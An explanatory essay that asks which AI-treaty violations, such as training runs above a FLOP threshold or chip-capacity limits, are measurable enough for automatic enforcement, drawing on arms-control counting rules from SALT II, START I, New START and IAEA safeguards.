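# Which AI treaty violations are measurable enough for automatic enforcement

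## What automatic enforcement means and what an AI treaty would limit

Under automatic enforcement, a fact specified in a treaty leads to a specified consequence without a further political decision. The clause linking the two is called an automatic trigger. Suppose a treaty bans training AI systems using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and a member state trains one using three times as many. Inspectors read the total from the data centre's records, and thirty days later every other member stops selling AI chips to that state. The penalty takes effect without a council meeting at which an ally could block it. Under discretionary enforcement, by contrast, states or a council decide case by case whether anyone broke the rules and what should follow.

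No treaty limiting advanced AI is in force. Researchers have drafted several, and automatic enforcement is worth considering because the central prohibitions in these drafts include numerical limits. An automatic trigger can work only if people can state and observe the forbidden act as a fact. That seems possible for a rule against training runs above 10^24 operations, but not for a rule against training dangerous systems.

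### Fact, finding and consequence

The example has three steps: the fact that the run used 3 × 10^24 operations, the official finding that the state violated the treaty, and the consequence, which is the halt in chip sales. A treaty can make any one of these steps automatic and leave the others to discretion.

Even whether the facts come to light may depend on someone's choice. Meters on the chips could send their totals to an inspectorate every hour, without anyone deciding whether to disclose them. But if only an intelligence agency has the evidence, it has to weigh whether to reveal what it knows and how it knows it.

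The finding is automatic if the treaty makes a certified reading conclusive, so that any total above the limit is a violation. It is discretionary if a council first hears the state's explanation (for example, that a meter was faulty or that a company acted without the government's knowledge) and then votes. The consequence is automatic if the treaty fixes it in advance, including its starting date and duration, and discretionary if the members can choose among protest, sanctions and doing nothing.

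Road law has some rules that can be enforced automatically and others that require judgment. If a speed camera records a car at 62 in a 50 zone, the driver gets a fixed fine by post, but on a charge of dangerous driving, a court has to decide whether the driving was dangerous.

In mixed designs, which automate either the finding of a violation or the penalty but not both, political pressure moves to the step that people still decide. If the penalty is fixed and severe but a council votes on the finding, members who dislike the penalty can vote that there was no violation. If the finding is mechanical but governments choose the response, they may do nothing even as the inspectorate certifies repeated violations.

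The most detailed of the drafts makes the case for taking some of these decisions away from governments fairly clear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that considers superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, an extinction risk. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, governed by an Executive Council with those two countries as its initial members. They are also the countries best placed to break the agreement, so if enforcement has to wait for the council, each would help decide any case against itself. The enforcement tools in the outline include sanctions, visa bans and the disruption of dangerous projects "if needed", and somebody would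 have to judge when the need had arisen.

However, an automatic trigger leads to the same penalty whether a state cheated, made an honest mistake, or was measured incorrectly. A wrongful penalty against a nuclear-armed state could do more harm than the violation it was meant to deter. Unlike an automatic trigger, a council can also consider circumstances that the treaty's drafters didn't foresee.

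Research on verification does not settle which steps should be automatic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. It covers whether inspectors could detect a violation, but not what would trigger a response or who would resolve disputes.

### Training, running and the arithmetic of chips

A current AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions or more in the biggest systems. Training sets these numbers. Roughly, a computer trains a language model by giving it a passage of text, comparing its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, adjusting the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeating this across an enormous body of text. Developers usually follow this with post-training, which starts from the existing weights and shapes the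 model for particular tasks.

Running a finished model is called inference. The weights don't change, and the chips do only the arithmetic needed for each answer. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but serving millions of users can add up to a great deal.

The drafts focus on training because most new capabilities come from it, and because limiting it leaves existing models in use. But the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, so Scher and colleagues would have inspectors first establish which they are doing. In October 2026, more than two dozen other researchers proposed building the distinction into the hardware, with a pause of perhaps ten years in which manufacturers would make only "inference-only" chips. Wesley Holliday, one of the group, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that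 these chips restrict certain operations required for training.

Training runs are usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it, and a treaty would need a rule for what counts toward that total. FLOP/s is a separate measure of hardware speed, the number of operations the hardware can perform per second.

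Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips alone doesn't show how much computing power they provide. The drafts and the research around them therefore often convert chips into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an accelerator (a chip specialised for AI work) introduced by the American company Nvidia in 2022. It can carry out roughly 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they average half their top speed, sixteen H100s would need about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to perform 10^24. Ten thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in a little over two days but would need more than six years to reach 10^27.

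### Why the drafts reach for chips

Chips are the easiest part of an AI system for a treaty to control. They are physical objects, expensive and specialised, and Scher and colleagues point out that frontier development takes thousands of them. Algorithms, data and finished weights are harder to control because algorithms are ideas and the other two are files that anyone with access can copy.

The chips also come from very few places. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, and only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce that high-bandwidth memory. An inspectorate could follow each new chip from the factory to the building where it ends up.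 In the worst case, governments could halt production by closing a handful of plants. These measures help with chips not yet made, but finding the ones that owners already have is harder.

Controlling chips is not enough to control AI, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. A fixed FLOP limit therefore permits stronger systems each year. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. No instrument can measure whether research "advances towards superintelligence", so enforcing that restriction would need a good deal of judgment, while the draft's FLOP limit looks well suited to an automatic trigger.

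### The proposed numbers

Four drafts specify how much computation they would allow: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of a longer essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's compilation.

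| Draft | Training banned above | Approval or licence required from | Limits on chip capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP, with monitoring | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 FLOP/s |
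| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 FLOP/s |

The loosest ban allows 1,000 times as much training compute as the strictest. Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence only for runs at least ten times larger than the largest that Scher and colleagues would permit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train gpt-oss-120B, an openly available model. Training another model with that much compute would violate their agreement, but the other three drafts' limits on training compute would allow it without a licence.

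Part of the gap exists because nobody knows at what scale training produces dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue for a low limit because setting it too high could be catastrophic. They also expect better algorithms to let a run of 10^24 FLOP produce more capable models by the time an agreement takes effect. They would allow the parties to change the numbers later. Given the same uncertainty, a less pessimistic drafter could decide that a ban on models already in everyday use is too strict.

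A lower limit can be harder to enforce automatically, even though comparing a total with 10^24 is as easy as comparing it with 10^27, because somebody has to observe the violation first. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden capacity becomes much harder to detect as the amount needed for a violation shrinks, because smaller facilities look like ordinary buildings. More actors can also afford to break a low limit, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A stricter limit may therefore lead to fewer dangerous runs being caught, even though it prohibits more of them.

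The limits in the last column require different evidence from the bans on training. Inspectors can show that a building holds too many chips with an inventory taken on one day, but to show that a run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, they need its history, possibly over months and across several sites. The two kinds of limit can also support each other. At the top speed that Miotti and colleagues would allow, 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s), a run would need more than three years to reach their ban of 10^27 FLOP, even with every chip fully used. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, which would cut that to less than four months. The lower cap would therefore give inspectors far longer to notice a forbidden run before it reached the banned amount of compute.

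An authority has to use judgment to decide whether a run deserves a licence, so that decision is a poor candidate for an automatic trigger. Starting a run without a licence is a much better candidate, because a register shows whether the developer held one that day.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are a long way from any of this. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. The United States and China are, however, holding talks on AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it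 was unclear which incidents would qualify.

These arrangements contain no limits on training or chips, and they have no verification or enforcement, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026). It classed them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and non-binding like the Cold War hotline, and explicitly not as arms control. The American side has been wary of anything more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, instead called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*).

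Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached an understanding on human control of military AI, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply. By early December neither government had announced a limit on training or on chips, and it was unclear whether the exchange due by November had taken place.

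Washington alone sets the hard technical limits that exist between the United States and China, through export controls. Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence in November, and the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further that month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. For a joint limit, the two sides would have to agree on what they are limiting. Trump told reporters in Shenzhen that minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but when asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

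## Six tests for a violation that can be enforced automatically

An automatic trigger needs more than the agreed definitions that Trump and Xi had yet to discuss. The literature on legal rules, bargaining and arms control suggests six tests for any prohibition that would carry an automatic penalty:

1. Definable: drafters can state the forbidden act as a fact before anyone commits it.
2. Observable: other parties can find out whether it happened.
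3. Attributable: they can tell which state is responsible.
4. Free of excuses: the violation is complete without an inquiry into the state's purpose or reasons.
5. Relevant: the forbidden act has a close connection to the danger.
6. Hard to sidestep: a state can't easily reach the same result by a permitted route.

A violation must pass the first four tests for automatic enforcement to be possible, and the last two for it to be worthwhile. Suppose a treaty imposed automatic sanctions on any state whose data centres have blue doors. This violation would pass only the first four tests. Inspectors could see the doors and identify the country without considering its motive, but the rule would do nothing about AI, and owners could quickly evade it by repainting.

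### Rules, standards and timing

Lawyers call a speed limit of 50 a rule and a ban on dangerous driving a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is settled rather than by how precise they are. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards, when it decides whether a particular driver was dangerous. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) treats the amount of detail as a separate matter. A compute limit with forty pages on what counts towards the total is therefore still a rule, and it can pass the first test as long as those pages are written before the training run starts.

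Rules take more work to write, because lawmakers have to investigate in advance, but they are then easier for people and courts to apply. The extra work is worthwhile when the same conduct comes up often. If eighty states each owed four declarations a year, an inspectorate would handle 320 filings a year, so it would make sense to settle the deadline once. Drafters would struggle to write a rule for a new training method that makes dangerous systems cheap to build, because it might turn up only once and in a form that nobody foresaw.

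In domestic law, courts can decide what a standard means and enforce their decision. No court can do this between the United States and China, so each government would decide for itself what "dangerous" means, probably in its own favour. Vague wording is therefore a bigger problem in a treaty than in domestic law. This is a reason to prefer rules, but rules can still be inaccurate. A flat ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would prohibit a harmless weather model trained with twice that amount and allow a dangerous model trained with half of it. Drafters could reduce these errors by adding detail, but an exemption for harmless models would again require someone to judge which models are harmless.

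### Lines that both sides recognise

Some precise lines hold better than others. Schelling (1980), an economist who studied bargaining between adversaries, asked why the two sides in the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other. They could have settled on using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and he thought some of these limits could have been more impartial. But both sides could understand "no gas" without explanation, whereas any version of "some gas" would have left them to work out how much, where and in what circumstances. In Korea the limit separated atomic weapons from all others, and Schelling thought a limit on their size would have been much harder to stabilise. He concluded that the terms of a tacit agreement must differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree".

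A limit of 10^24 FLOP is a matter of degree. This is less of a problem for a negotiated treaty than Schelling's argument might suggest, because he was writing about tacit agreements and those reached through partial or haphazard negotiation, and he extended the argument to full negotiation only with caution. Diplomats who can talk for months can agree on a number, as the naval powers did for tonnage and gun calibre between the world wars.

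A numerical limit on training compute is hard to defend when a state wants to change it. If a state trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and offers to stop there, nothing in the technology makes the old limit more natural than the new one, and existing drafts already disagree about where the limit should be. A ban on all new training would be a clearer line, like "no gas", and the proposed decade of inference-only chips comes close to such a ban.

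A clear line still needs a penalty that deters states from crossing it. In a later passage, reproduced in the blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling attributes the restraint on gas to the threat that the other side would use it too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed chemical agents in war, but he thought it only gave both sides an agreement that they could keep if they chose to. With AI, responding in kind to a forbidden training run would mean carrying out another one, which the treaty exists to prevent, so the penalty would have to be something else, such as a halt in chip sales.

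A government that wants to gain ground without a war can also look for gaps in the other side's red line. The line may be vague, it may fail to cover some way of gaining ground, or crossings may be impossible to detect. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the road, rail and water routes into West Berlin without firing on the Western garrisons. Attacking the troops would probably have meant war, but after the closure the Western governments would themselves have had to risk a fight to reopen the routes.

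An AI treaty that registered chips in commercial data centres but not on military bases would have a similar gap. More exact wording about the commercial chips would not close it, because a state that used unregistered chips on a military base would not be breaking the rule. A prohibition can therefore pass the first test and still fail the sixth.

### What else inspectors learn

The second test is harder than it looks, because a state that lets inspectors check one thing usually shows them others. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model the problem with two states. One could arm in secret, and the other watches it and can retaliate. A deal without inspections is possible if

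δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheating state is when newly armed than under punishment. S is the two sides' total gain from the deal compared with punishment, and δ discounts the future. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward the cheating state could lose, multiplied by the chance that it loses this reward because the watching state discovers either the new weapons or the work in progress.

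Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1, k is 0.2, S is 2 and G is 10, with δ close enough to 1 to ignore. The temptation is then 0.8, and the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least one in three. If G alone doubles to 20, the chance has to be about 89%. The more a state could gain from a violation, the more observable the violation must be. Governments that expect a secret training run to bring a lasting lead over every rival would need to be nearly certain of detecting one.

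If a government's own intelligence can't provide that certainty, it needs inspections. The second condition is that inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. In the model, the two states can always reach a deal if inspections give away nothing else of military value. They can't reach one when catching cheating requires more openness than is safe.

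Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. The ships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about their numbers and guns. Spies would miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought this mattered little. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material had fallen.

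In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to limit what inspections revealed when they negotiated the treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Its later proposal covered one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The equivalent for AI would be a meter that reports only the total number of operations. According to an article in War on the Rocks, AI verification must be designed to filter information in this way, though nobody knows whether the filtering would work against a determined state.

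*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. The difference depends on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for a deal | Warships: possible, with little or no inspection |
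| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: possible, with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons and drones: the "dead zone" |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States have accepted this because nuclear plants are separate from most of their other military secrets. In the dead zone, inspectors would have to look closely at technology that is used everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe place five technologies there, including biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States have reached only one agreement on any of the five, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has serious verification problems.

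Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Military and civilian systems would look alike, and a rival would need access to their inner workings to tell them apart. They suggest that states limit behaviour instead, although states could then respond only after the damage was done.

That verdict applies to limits on military AI, but the draft AI agreements would cap all large training runs. Inspectors could measure a run's total compute without knowing what the model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easier to check but might have harmed their economies too much. A FLOP limit is also easier to check and has a similar economic drawback.

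As the War on the Rocks article points out, one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so a monitor who checks the cluster's total could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips.

### Responsibility and excuses

Suppose a company based in one country rents chips in a second through a subsidiary in a third. Everyone may agree that its training run broke the limit but disagree about which country committed the violation. A treaty could make each state responsible for all the chips on its territory, whoever uses them, so that the third test would depend on where the chips are. This works less well if the company spreads the run over several countries and none hosts enough of it to break the limit.

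The fourth test depends on similar choices by the drafters. They can decide that a state is in violation even if a company deceived it, just as the owner of a speeding car may get the fine whoever was driving. This is harsh, and a state will accept it more readily if the penalty is small. If the drafters allow excuses, somebody has to judge them. A short list of exceptions that inspectors can verify, such as a certified power failure on the day a report was due, would do less harm to automatic enforcement than a general defence of good faith.

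### The argument against capability and purpose as triggers

The tests support the argument that an AI treaty can't use a system's capability or a project's purpose as an automatic trigger. Automatic consequences need undisputed facts, and states will dispute what a system can do and what a project is for. This argument is mostly right, but both premises need some correction.

The first is too strong as stated. Drivers dispute speed-camera readings, and a state facing sanctions would dispute almost anything. A treaty needs a way to settle such disputes without a political decision, for example by making a certified reading conclusive or by adopting conventions for what counts towards a limit.

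Governments can draw a false conclusion from an undisputed fact. Nobody doubted that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and senior American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his own life, since the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The most sensitive sites were his palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The evidence would have supported an automatic penalty for obstructing inspectors, but not one for possessing weapons.

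The dispute over the Space Shuttle is good evidence for the second premise. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would not use it as a weapon. Both positions made sense, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it. Vaynman and Volpe found that the American side struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to verify its assurance. Inspecting the Shuttle more closely could not have shown what a later crew would do with it.

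To limit capability, a treaty could set a maximum score on a particular benchmark. Whether a system exceeded that score would be a matter of fact, but the parties would argue about whether the benchmark measured the danger. So a treaty can't use capability or purpose itself as an automatic trigger, but it can use a measurable substitute, such as training compute. The substitute also has to pass the fifth and sixth tests, and compute is weaker on those because algorithms keep improving.

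### Three inspections or seven

Even measurable limits face the objection that agreeing on a fact is itself political. One example is the early 1963 talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, which War on the Rocks uses as a warning for AI. An underground explosion is a physical fact, but seismologists couldn't always tell one from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

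Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Inspections that reduced the doubt also created opportunities for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive verification.

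Politics does decide how much evidence is enough, as the objection says, but governments can make that decision once, before anyone is accused. If the two sides had settled on five inspections, nobody would have needed to vote on whether the fifth was allowed. This is Kaplow's point about timing, applied to evidence. Some disputes would have remained, because some tremors would have gone unexplained after five inspections, and an automatic trigger would have needed a rule for those too. Automatic penalties may also make the original agreement harder to reach, because each side knows it can't soften the consequences later.

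Political interests can also affect enforcement after a treaty is signed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government is typically reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. A government with that motive might refuse to confirm a violation it had seen itself. This is a reason to let instruments or an independent inspectorate determine whether a violation occurred, although governments would still control the inspectors' budget and access to sites.

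### Two prohibitions compared

Two rules near opposite extremes show how the tests work together. One requires each state to file a report by a fixed date, and the other bans research towards superintelligence.

| Test | Missed filing date | "No research towards superintelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| Definable | Yes, with a date, a time zone and a list of required contents | No, since researchers disagree about what leads to superintelligence |
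| Observable | Yes, if the inspectorate issues public receipts | Rarely, since research may be a conversation or notes on a laptop |
| Attributable | Yes, the state itself owes the report | Often unclear, since teams work across borders |
| Free of excuses | Yes, if the treaty allows none or lists them | No, since "towards" makes direction or purpose part of the offence |
| Relevant | Indirectly, because reports help inspectors find dangerous activity | Yes, if superintelligence is the danger |
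| Hard to sidestep | No, a state can file a false report on time | No, a laboratory can describe the work as something else |

The filing date passes the first four tests almost by design. An automatic penalty would get reports in on time, but it would not make them true. Inspectors would need other evidence to show that a report was false, which would be much harder than showing that one was missing.

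The research ban targets the danger much more directly, but it fails nearly all the other tests. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computation. A hospital could use the method to build a cheaper diagnostic system, and another developer could use it to train a far more capable model without exceeding 10^24 FLOP. Because the same discovery serves both purposes, inspectors could read all the code and still disagree about whether the work was research towards superintelligence.

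Drafters could replace the general ban with a list of forbidden topics. That would help with the first and fourth tests, but researchers could move to topics that weren't on the list. Inspectors would also still have to read notes and code and interview staff. These sources hold a laboratory's most valuable secrets, so the conflict between transparency and security would be at its worst. Enforcement would have to stay discretionary.

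## Counting rules: how arms control made limits measurable by agreement

The ban on research towards superintelligence fails mainly because outsiders can't see what it forbids. Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem. Warheads are hidden from satellites under a missile's nose cone, and for much of the Cold War neither superpower would let the other's inspectors look. So the two sides agreed how many warheads each missile would count as carrying.

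A counting rule is an agreement on what counts towards a limit and by how much, even where the result differs from the real number. Negotiators choose something the other side can observe, such as a missile silo, give it a fixed value, such as ten warheads, and accept the error. A hundred such silos then count as 1,000 warheads, even if some are empty and some of the missiles carry only six. The total may be wrong, but both governments get the same one. That makes the limit a bright line, because anyone with the same facts reaches the same answer on whether a state has crossed it.

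The nuclear treaties show how to measure compliance but not how to automate enforcement. None set a penalty for exceeding a limit, and complaints went to a joint commission of the two governments.

### SALT II: one test counts for the whole type

The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, and later to 2,250. At most 1,200 of these could be launchers for missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target. Such a missile could look the same from above as one with a single warhead.

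The parties therefore counted missiles by type. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979; Federation of American Scientists' copy) puts every missile of a type in the restricted category after a single flight test with two or more independently targetable warheads, even if later tests use only one. Each side could watch the other's flight tests from a distance, so nobody had to open a missile. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the parties went further and agreed to count every launcher in the area.

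To evade the rule, a state could have rehearsed the release of ten warheads while releasing only six, so the parties limited the number of release manoeuvres in a test, whether or not anything left the missile. They also had to define a "new type" of missile, since each side could have only one new type. A missile was new if it used a different kind of propellant or number of stages, or if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload differed by more than 5% from those of earlier missiles.

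The negotiators avoided arguing about an aircraft's purpose by counting any aircraft of a bomber type as a bomber unless it had visible features showing that it couldn't do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, and it agreed to give them such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force. In the Space Shuttle dispute, American negotiators could only promise not to use the Shuttle as a weapon. The bomber rule required the owner to change the aircraft itself, so the other side didn't need to believe a promise.

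The United States never ratified SALT II, but Presidents Carter and Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

### START I: a fixed number for each missile

The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* (2009) explains that the parties attributed an agreed number of warheads to each missile or bomber, and that each side then monitored the missiles and bombers.

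For existing missile types, the parties recorded the number of warheads each missile counted as carrying in a shared database. For new types, they used the highest number of warheads in any flight test. A state might have tried to lower this number by testing a large missile with very few warheads, so many new types also had a minimum count based on the weight the missile could lift. The State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* also specifies when a weapon begins to count. A silo counted once builders had poured its concrete, or twelve months after they started digging, whichever came first.

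START I also gave inspectors the right to look at individual missiles, and the counting rule made their job easier. They only had to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it, so a state could load fewer without revealing its plans for the rest. If a state wanted its missiles to count as carrying fewer warheads, it had to make the change hard to reverse. For the American Minuteman III, this meant destroying the platform that held the warheads and installing a new one.

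The treaty counted fewer warheads on bombers than they could carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty allowed it to carry up to twenty. A Soviet one counted as eight and was allowed up to sixteen. These numbers applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind. A bomber that carried only other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, whatever its load.

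Some of the resulting counts were absurd. The State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010) lists empty silos that still counted as holding Peacekeeper missiles years after the Air Force had retired the missiles. It also lists 96 launch tubes, on four converted submarines, that could no longer hold ballistic missiles. These are probably the 96 launchers credited with 576 warheads in the American figures for 2009. If so, about a tenth of the warheads in the official American total were assigned to launchers that held no missiles. The rule still worked because both sides knew about the error and could reproduce it.

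### New START: real warheads on missiles, nominal ones on bombers

New START, which replaced START I in 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026, allowed 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its rule for missiles was much more accurate, because the text in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* counted the warheads actually on each missile.

This accuracy required more monitoring. Under START I, an observer who could count silos and identify the missile type could work out the warhead total. New START required the parties to notify each other whenever a missile entered or left its launcher and to give every missile a unique identifier. Inspectors could also check the warheads on individual missiles, though inspections stopped years before the treaty expired.

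The negotiators accepted a less accurate count for bombers. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, no matter how many weapons it could carry.

### One force, several totals

The choice of counting rule can change the warhead total for the same bombers almost fivefold. In January 2009, the American bomber force had 216 aircraft that counted under START I, including 94 B-52s equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles and 122 other nuclear bombers, according to the State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. START I counted each of those B-52s as ten warheads and each of the other bombers as one, for a total of 94 × 10 + 122 = 1,062 warheads. The total would have been 216 under New START, which counted every bomber as one warhead.

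The gap is widest for the cruise-missile bombers:

| Cruise-missile bombers, January 2009 | Aircraft | START I count | Count under New START's rule | Most that START I let them carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94 | 940 | 94 | 1,880 |
| Russia | 77 | 616 | 77 | 1,232 |

The last column shows maximum loads, and the actual loads were probably much lower. The United States said it intended to use only 60 of its bombers for nuclear missions, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The New START Treaty* (2010).

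For missiles, START I overcounted warheads instead. It counted eight warheads on each of the 336 American Trident II missiles, a total of 2,688. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that a Trident could hold up to twelve warheads but carried about four on average, so the real total was closer to 1,350. The group noted that the overcount served a purpose because it reflected how many warheads a country could quickly add to missiles that weren't full.

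For the whole American force in 2009, they gave a total of 5,916 warheads under START I and about 1,762 under New START's rules. The total fell by 70% without anyone moving a weapon. (The official New START count for March 2012 was close to this estimate, at 1,737, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012), although the force had changed by then.)

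The State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010) described the new limit of 1,550 warheads as 74% lower than START I's limit of 6,000. The arithmetic is correct, but most of the apparent cut came from the new counting rules. FLOP limits in draft AI treaties could cause the same confusion, because two drafts with the same limit could allow quite different training runs if they count FLOP differently.

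### Eight kilograms of plutonium

A counting rule can also set a threshold for a danger that increases gradually. More plutonium makes a bomb easier to build, but there is no exact amount at which the danger begins. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear plants for missing material that a state could use in a bomb. It therefore uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which it can't rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which includes an allowance for losses during manufacture.

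The 8 kg figure does not correspond to any physical threshold. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has acknowledged that 4 kg could be enough for a bomb. In the 1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could use much less, and that the agency should lower its figure to 1 kg.

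The agency kept the figure of 8 kg, which its inspectors use to decide how often to visit a plant and how much to measure. For separated plutonium, they aim to detect the loss of this amount, called one significant quantity, within about a month. The figure is used to plan inspections and doesn't change the legal prohibition, so diverting 7 kg would still violate a state's obligations.

The convention also can't make the scales more accurate. Suppose a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities, so the agency needs cameras, seals and frequent inspections as well. If a treaty imposed automatic sanctions whenever 8 kg seemed to be missing, it would punish the plant's owner for ordinary measurement error.

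### The incentive to build what counts least

States have a reason to build more of whatever a counting rule undercounts. The arms control agreements of the 1970s are the strongest evidence for this objection. In 1972 the superpowers froze their numbers of strategic missile launchers but didn't limit the warheads each missile could carry. A state could therefore replace a missile's single warhead with three without using more of its allowance. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes that the continuing growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of both SALT agreements.

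The United States had successfully tested these missiles before the talks opened in late 1969, so the launcher limits can't explain why it developed them. But the limits allowed these missiles while ruling out the alternative of building more launchers.

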